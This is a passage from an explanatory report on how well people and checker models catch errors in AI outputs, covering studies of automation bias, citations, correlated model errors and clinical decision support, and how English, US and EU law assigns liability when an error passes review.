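When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the junior ones to read the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would not see this difference and might decide that it could safely leave the review to junior staff.

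The suggestions were simulated and consisted of only a category. A language model's suggestion also comes with reasons, which could help a radiologist spot a mistake or persuade her to accept it.

### Fluent answers and explanations

A common worry is that people trust language models too much because the models write so well. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

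Shaw and Nave came fairly close to measuring how often reviewers catch model errors. They gave members of the public reasoning problems and the option of consulting a chatbot, which they had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Futurism reports that in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

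This is one of the few experiments that measured how often people reject both wrong and right answers. Participants rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. At those rates, people checking 1,000 answers, 4% of them wrong, would catch 8 of the 40 errors and raise about 70 false alarms. The chatbot would still improve their average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, the point at which the gain from right answers equals the loss from wrong ones (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). Because the wrong answers were always confident, the experiment can't show that confidence misled people.

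Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a model's answer, and half of these answers were right. The answers included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table restates the results as detection rates and false alarm rates.

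| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, but most of their benefit for detecting wrong answers disappeared when an explanation was also present. Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The rates therefore don't apply to an auditor who knows her subject, and the differences between the rows are more informative.

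Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the population of Brazil as 213 million and that of South America as 430 million, yet concluded that more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Contradictions therefore help reviewers catch errors, and if a new model makes the same factual mistakes in more coherent prose, its errors may become harder to catch.

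These results raise doubts about explanations as an aid to review, which regulators often recommend. The FDA wants doctors to see the basis for a recommendation, and the FRC suggests showing auditors the steps behind an answer. Kim and colleagues' results support the FDA's position if "basis" means sources that the doctor can open. They give less support to the FRC's suggestion, although an experienced auditor may benefit more from an explanation than a member of the public would.

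### Citations

Sources can help reviewers only if they open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Most of those who clicked still got the answer wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

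Citations can also raise trust without anyone reading them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot any questions they liked. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and even hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. Random citations did not raise trust among people who checked them, who rated those answers 7.55 out of 10 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations.

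*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar effect in a large set of votes in which users chose between two answers. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim didn't significantly reduce an answer's popularity. The votes don't show whether users relied on the answers they preferred, but the results strongly suggest that most of them weren't reading the sources.

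Other studies had different results. In *SciArena* (2025), where people vote on answers about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. The human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the list of references, and preferred fewer citations overall. The most likely reason is that people who ask about research papers know more about the subject and care more about references than people who ask a chatbot everyday questions.

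Auditors and doctors are probably more like the second group. But those judges penalised a mismatch they could see on the page without opening a source. An analyst reading the report on the nine cash deposits might notice that a citation is missing from the list but not discover that the customer's profile dates from 2021.

### Whether a reviewer improves on the model

A firm may also want to know whether reviewed results are better than the model's own, and in many experiments they aren't.

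In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

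Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI, with 420 mostly newer papers. AI agents did nearly all the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples. They found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on far less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone.

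Review can do harm through false alarms. The better model in the bank example makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If the analysts catch four of them but replace 1% of the 980 correct recommendations with wrong ones, there will be about 26 errors, more than without review. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations that they could wrongly change.

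People can also lose the benefit of a good model by ignoring it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that doctors given access to GPT-4 did not make significantly better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. Yet *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the model did well on its own.

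These results don't show that a firm should drop review wherever its model is more accurate than its staff. Most of the experiments tested people and AI working on a task together, not a professional checking finished work against its sources. The results also varied widely between experiments. An average gives all errors equal weight, while an auditor would accept several needless queries to find one missing refund clause.

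The difference between average performance and detection may also explain why two findings seem to conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, whereas explanations made participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues worse at rejecting wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, then at the rates Kim and colleagues measured, an explanation raises people's overall accuracy from 63% to 72%, because they accept more of the model's right answers. It also lowers the share of the model's errors that they catch, from 22% to 17%. A firm that evaluates its tool by overall accuracy would count the explanations as a success and might not notice that its reviewers were catching fewer errors.

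## Ways to make review catch more

In the first Lahore trial, errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled doctors despite their 20 hours of AI training. Researchers in the city have since tested whether a warning would help.

### Warnings on doubtful outputs

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light.

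According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red. One of the three models had also produced the advice the doctors were reading, so only two of the ratings came from other models.

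Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference to the three sound cases, they raised scores on the faulty ones by about 15 points. This is a useful gain for a few extra model calls per case, though the confidence interval includes very small gains. The doctors saw the test accuracy and the light together, so the trial can't show which helped.

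The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, and a warning can also be wrong. Suppose a bank's analysts catch 30% of errors without warnings. With warnings they catch 60% of the errors that get a red light, but only 10% of the others, because they relax when the light is green. These numbers are invented. If the system flags 80% of errors, the analysts catch

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

If it flags only 40% of errors, they catch 30%, the same as without warnings, and with a worse system they would catch fewer.

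Analysts may learn to ignore warnings if most of them are false. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the system flags 32 of those along with 10% of the sound ones. Then 96 of its 128 warnings are false. The doctors in Lahore had less reason to ignore warnings because half of the recommendations they reviewed were wrong.

Planted errors are also a favourable test for this kind of warning. ChatGPT hadn't made them itself, so GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of recognising them, but GPT-5.1 might well give its own mistakes a high rating.

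### A second model as checker

A firm can also have a second model look for specific errors. The best recent tests of this used scientific papers with planted errors.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing.

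The models had only the altered papers, whereas a firm can give its checker both the contract and the summary. That may not be enough, because models in AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Litvak cites, were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given the original document.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested how well twelve systems found them. One was their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools that run calculations and download the cited papers. The table compares Skepthical with the best single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

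| Planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citation | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Wrong number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| Other, such as a contradiction | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

GPT-5.5 was much worse at finding misreported citations in astrophysics, probably because it was less familiar with that literature. A company's contracts and a bank's customer files are private, so a model won't have seen them in training, and the astrophysics result is the better guide to how many errors it would catch in work based on them.

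It seems safer to require reviewers, whether human or AI, to open cited sources than to make it optional. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to download them, found 47%. People who review a model's answers also often leave its links unopened.

Detailed instructions helped some models find many more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 37% with 978 lines of instructions, while GPT-5.5 improved by less than one percentage point. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the numbers and figures against the text. They found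 fewer errors when they could see the figures than when they had only the text.

GPT-5.5 and Skepthical did much better than the models tested in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). That study planted 713 errors in papers, and the best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. The tests used different errors, so the figures measure progress only roughly.

Evidence on checking extracted data, such as a table of contract terms, is older. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find errors planted in a table that a researcher had compiled from ten documents. The errors included changed dates and swapped columns, and the model detected 2 of the 39. The test was in autumn 2024, and a current model would probably do much better, but a firm should plant errors in its own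 tables before it relies on a model to check them.

A checker also raises false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the systems on unaltered papers and found that, for most of them, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But among flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of the flags raised, whereas false alarm rates for human reviewers are shares of the sound passages checked. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were justified.

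### Errors that models share

Suppose a summary tool makes 100 errors and two checkers each miss 20. If they miss errors for unrelated reasons, the second checker finds 80% of what the first missed, and 4 errors remain. If they miss errors for the same reason, all 20 remain. For example, both might overlook a refund because it is in an annex headed "Acceptance testing" and the contract never uses the word "refund".

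Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of errors that both checkers miss. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares that each one misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

When each misses 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, which is the 4% above if the correlation is 0 and rises to 20% if it is 1.

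Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge simple claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25. If two checkers each missed 20% of errors and their misses were correlated at that level, 8% of errors would get past both, twice as many as if their misses were unrelated.

Using a checker from a different developer may do little to reduce the errors that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading models' judgements from their internal calculations. For pairs from different model families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the calculations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker's accuracy matters too. If the firm replaces its second checker with a less similar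 one that misses 30% of errors, and the correlation falls to 0.15, both checkers will miss almost 9% of errors, slightly more than before.

Other studies found stronger overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations among people are typically 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from other research. Some of the overlap between models must come from events that would have surprised anyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem of overlap.

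Shared errors weaken majority votes in particular. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

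Passing on everything that any checker flags is therefore better for finding errors than requiring a majority. Litvak's eleven systems together found 93 of 100 errors this way. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 alone but added more to the best model's result than any other system did. Running the same model three times found nothing new. But the systems tended to miss the same errors. All eleven missed seven of the 100, whereas they would have missed only about one in 6,500 if their misses had been unrelated. All seven were omissions, which are also the errors human reviewers are least likely to notice.

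### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Another approach is to save reviewers' time for the cases that need it. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for making their homes more energy-efficient. The programme received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven documents each. GPT-4o read the invoices and other documents, and software compared them with the application form. A reviewer had to check any mismatch, such as a claim for €1,323 with an invoice for €1,254, but could move on if the two matched.

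In a test of 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the checks. Productivity rose by only 20.1% after the system's introduction, so the skipped checks were probably the quick ones. Some reviewers also lost confidence in the system after seeing errors, most of them minor.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign of fewer mistakes. But applicants have little reason to appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received, so the programme would have to check a random sample of the matches to find those errors.

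The system works well for invoices because it compares two documents. A model that reads only one contract has to flag its own uncertainty, and it won't flag a refund clause it missed. Sending a case to a person only when two models disagree has a similar weakness. If each model misses 20% of errors and both miss the same 8%, then the second model also misses 40% of the errors that the first one misses, and those errors produce no disagreement.

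### Planting errors and judging first

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors as researchers do, by planting known errors in the work they review. Suppose a bank has 20 analysts who each review 300 alerts a week, and it deliberately makes 1% of the recommendations wrong. That gives 60 planted errors a week. At eight minutes per alert, reviewing them takes the team eight hours, or 1% of its review time. If the analysts have caught 72 of 120 after two weeks, the bank can estimate their detection rate at 60%, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

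The planted errors need to resemble those the tool makes. The models found nearly all of Litvak's errors until he began to delete text as well as alter it. A bank could likewise remove the branch manager's note about the insurance limit from some drafts. It would also have to make sure it corrects every planted error before closing the alert. Planting errors might make analysts more careful, because they would know that errors are fairly common. The method is well established for measuring reviewers in experiments, but using it to improve their daily work is still a proposal.

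Asking reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the model's answer should stop it from influencing them. An analyst who has already decided that nine deposits just under $10,000 look suspicious has to change her mind before she can accept the model's advice to close the alert. But she must do the whole investigation herself, so the model saves her no time.

A quicker version is for the auditor to write down only what she expects to find. Before opening the summary of the software contract, she could list the terms such contracts usually contain, including price, delivery, support and refunds. She would then notice that the summary doesn't cover refunds. This too is an unproven proposal, but it takes a few minutes and targets omissions, which the other methods handle badly.

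### When the model checks the professional

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician judges first and the model checks her work. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As they type, a tool called AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to open a red one before she continues, and she always makes the final decision.

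*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the AI tool with 49 who didn't, over 39,849 visits. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

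OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it. The panel saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

The tool had little effect until Penda worked on how clinicians used it. In the first month, clinicians left a red signal unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the control group, where the tool ran without showing its output. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The unresolved share fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards.

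Timing and thresholds also mattered. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and didn't want to change it. Early versions gave too many red signals for incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the rule for them.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Their randomised trial covered 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8%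 higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit to patients, though it doesn't rule out a modest one.

The notes improved again, with experts more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Better notes are compatible with similar rates of treatment failure, because about 98% of patients in each group avoided it, so correcting an error would often not change the outcome within two weeks.

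Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red signals. The experts rated 92% of the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably to follow too little of it. This may be partly because the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

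Individual catches can still matter a lot. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who may need surgery. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

The model cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. A bank could use the same arrangement to check an analyst's reasons for closing an alert. The bank might gain less than Penda did, where the results imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits. It would also give up the time it hoped to save by letting a model write the first draft.

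### When checking takes longer than doing the work

If a reviewer redoes every output that she rejects, then

time with the model = time to check + share rejected × time to redo.

The model saves time only if checking its recommendations and redoing the rejected ones takes less time than doing the task without it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to investigate an alert herself and decides 4% of alerts wrongly. The model gets 10% wrong. She can check its recommendation in 5 minutes and catch 30% of the errors, or in 15 minutes and catch 80%. Either way, she also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, and she always decides correctly when she redoes an alert.

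| For 100 alerts | Checking | Redoing rejected work | Total | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | 2,000 minutes | 4 |
| Model and quick check | 500 minutes | 150 minutes | 650 minutes | 7 |
| Model and thorough check | 1,500 minutes | 250 minutes | 1,750 minutes | 2 |

The thorough check saves only an eighth of the analyst's time. If it took more than 17.5 minutes per alert, the analyst would be faster without the model. It might easily take that long if she has to search the whole customer file for omissions, since that search is most of the original investigation.

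The quick check takes 1,100 fewer minutes than the thorough one but leaves five more errors, so it saves 220 minutes for each extra error. A bank that considers only its own time should therefore choose the thorough check if a missed error takes it more than 220 minutes to put right. Much of the work may fall to someone else, as when the MHRA spent over 20 hours instead of about 4 on one company's AI-written reply.

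A second model costs little to run, but people may need a lot of time to assess its comments. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak 30 cents per paper and produced about 51 comments on each. If a person needs five minutes to assess a comment, that is more than four hours of work per paper. A firm that compares checkers by price or by the number of errors they find should also count the comments its staff would have to assess.

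## Liability: who answers for an error that passed review

How much a firm spends on checking depends partly on what a missed error would cost it, which depends on who is held responsible for the error. There are four main ways to hold someone responsible.

| | Who brings the case | What they have to show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability to a regulator | A regulator such as the FRC | The firm broke a rule or professional standard, whether or not anyone lost money | A fine, or limits on the firm's work |
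| Professional discipline | A professional body or tribunal | An individual's conduct fell below the profession's standards | A reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to practise |
| Negligence | The person harmed | Someone who owed them a duty was careless and so caused the harm | Compensation |
| Product liability | The person harmed | A defective product caused the harm, even if its maker was careful | Compensation from the maker |

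A client can also rely on its contract with the firm, and the dispute may end in a refund, as Deloitte's did in Australia.

English law is a useful starting point because lawyers recently set out how it applies to AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by six barristers, including Lavy and Munden. It doesn't bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive. Whittaker, who advised on the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI cases have reached the courts. Lawyers' answers are therefore still largely predictions.

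### A missed diagnosis

Suppose the man with chest pain goes to an NHS hospital in England. The software suggests acid reflux, the doctor agrees and sends him home, and that night he has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart.

A patient harmed by an AI error that passed a hospital doctor's review can't sue the software, because AI has no legal personality. He would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital, because the trust is liable for its employees' negligence. He has to prove that the doctor was careless and that her carelessness caused the damage.

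English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether a doctor was negligent. A doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, provided that this opinion withstands logical analysis. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary on clinical cases by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes the test as likely to remain central. Suppose a doctor follows software's suggestion and wrongly rules out a man's heart attack without the usual tests. The man would need an expert to testify that no responsible doctor would have done this, whatever the software suggested. His case would be weaker if the software had misread a subtle pattern that few doctors could check.

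A trust also owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, meaning it can pass on the work but not the responsibility. Mishcon de Reya concludes that a trust is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it wasn't negligent in allowing its use. Clyde & Co agrees that a trust can't escape liability by blaming a defective tool, but expects defendants to argue that a claim fails if the doctor was right to rely on the output. Both firms could be correct. The trust may be liable if the developer was careless, but if nobody was careless, the patient may get nothing from the trust or the developer.

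The man also has to prove that the doctor's mistake caused the damage. If prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 60 of 100 patients like him, the mistake more likely than not caused it, and he can recover full compensation. If the figure is 40, he normally gets nothing, although the doctor was just as careless. Courts sometimes relax this rule when several causes contributed to one injury, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do so for AI.

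He may also need to show what would have happened if the doctor had used the software properly. Clyde & Co warns that this may be hard to reproduce. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then, and even the same model may give a different answer.

The patient could also sue the developer. According to Whittaker, the taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable in negligence, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A company that sells a chest-pain tool is therefore more likely to be liable than the maker of a chatbot that a doctor happens to consult. Strict product liability probably won't help the patient, because the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside a physical product, such as a scanner, but probably not software alone. The Law Commission,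 which advises on law reform, is reviewing this.

### A misstatement in audited accounts

In the audit of the £1.2 million software contract, the model left out the refund clause, two people approved the result, and the accounts included £1.1 million of revenue too early. Suppose the system fails its test in February and the customer gets its money back. Three parties then lose money and want the audit firm to pay.

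| Who wants to sue | Their loss | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It paid its directors £200,000 in bonuses on profits it hadn't made | It knew about the refund clause itself, and it may be able to get the bonuses back |
| An investor | She bought shares after reading the accounts, and they fell by £150,000 | The auditor normally owed her no duty |
| A bank | It lent the company £400,000 and won't get it back | The auditor normally owed it no duty either |

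The company has the best claim because it hired the auditor. It must show that a competent auditor would have found the clause, which seems likely for a contract of this size, and that the company would not then have paid the bonuses. The firm could reply that the company's own staff were careless. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held the auditor liable for a large loss but halved the damages for this reason.

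The investor's difficulty comes from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that it had made a loss. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, even if they had been negligent. It made no difference that Caparo already owned shares when it bought more.

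Under *Caparo*, a court imposes a duty only if the loss was foreseeable, the parties had a sufficiently close relationship, and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Any auditor can foresee that investors will read the accounts. But the judges held that the law requires audits so that the shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not so that individuals can decide which shares to buy. Without a limit on who is owed a duty, one mistake could make an auditor liable to any number of strangers for any amount.

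An auditor can still owe a duty to an outsider if she knows that a particular person will rely on her work for a particular purpose. If the bank had asked the firm to confirm the figures for this loan, and the firm had done so without a disclaimer, the bank might have a claim. Using a language model doesn't change this. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of the taskforce's draft, likewise says that liability for purely financial loss depends on a "special relationship".

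American investors have more options. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor over a material misstatement in the accounts it certified, and the auditor then has to show that it investigated reasonably.

In England, most investors who rely on an audit depend on the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), to hold the auditor to account. The FRC can investigate the firm and the partner even if nobody can sue them. The lawyers Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, expect the FRC to ask why the firm chose the AI tool, how the firm tested it, how far the audit team used it, how the team reviewed the output and why the team considered the output reliable.

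### Following, overriding or not using a model

A professional is not automatically negligent for following a model's wrong answer, overriding a correct one or not using a model at all. A court judges her conduct by what a competent colleague would have done at the time, not by the outcome.

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion is at risk of liability if she didn't understand the tool, used it for something it wasn't suited to, or skipped a check that other doctors would have made. Jones and Highley expect the same for auditors, for whom an error in the tool is unlikely to be a defence by itself. Clyde & Co advises doctors who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed with it. Doctors have at least as much reason to record why they disagreed, since overriding a correct suggestion requires a medical reason.

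Failing to use AI may also become negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the proposed test, which compares the radiologist with a reasonable colleague of similar seniority in the same field. The court would rely on professional guidance and expert evidence to decide whether that colleague should have used AI. For most language models, the evidence is probably still too thin to support a negligence claim. Even the large trial at Penda Health found better notes but no proven benefit to patients, so an expert would struggle to argue that every competent clinician must use such a tool.

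Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors could also become evidence in court. At least 13 of the 20 doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues missed each planted error, so a defendant might argue that a competent doctor could easily have missed the same thing. That argument shouldn't always succeed, because the Bolam test concerns what responsible doctors accept as proper practice, and they may well consider it improper to send an unread draft, however many of their colleagues do it. But if a careful doctor with enough time would also have missed the error, the claim against the reviewer should fail. The patient would then have a better case against whoever chose or built the tool.

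### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, and the outcome may influence them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to consider a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50% did if the AI had also missed the bleed, but this difference could be due to chance. If the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient.

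Mock jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This gives hospitals another reason to measure their tools' error rates, because without those rates jurors know only that the AI was right in the case before them.

Penn State's article mainly covers a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed. The AI had again flagged the scan correctly. When the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI's warning, nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care. When he read it once before the warning and again after it, 53% did. Penn State describes the jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but by these figures they were about 40% more likely.

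The second radiologist made the same mistake and caused the patient the same harm, but he had evidently taken more care. His workflow resembles the proposal that reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing the model's answer. The experiment shows that this workflow may reduce blame, but it does not show that the workflow reduces errors.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries that radiologists now have too much reason to agree with AI. If a radiologist wrongly overrides an AI warning, the warning becomes evidence against him, but juries never hear about the false alarms he correctly overrides because no one sues over them. He can protect himself by following up every warning, but patients then face needless tests and anxiety.

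These percentages don't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and decide together, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did for the doctor who accepted a diagnosis of reflux.

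### The EU's new product liability law

A patient in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software. According to its preamble, this includes cloud-based AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool can also be a manufacturer.

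The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving a defect could be difficult, because nobody can expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time, so one wrong answer may not be enough.

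The directive makes the proof easier in two ways. If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must also presume a defect in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
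- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

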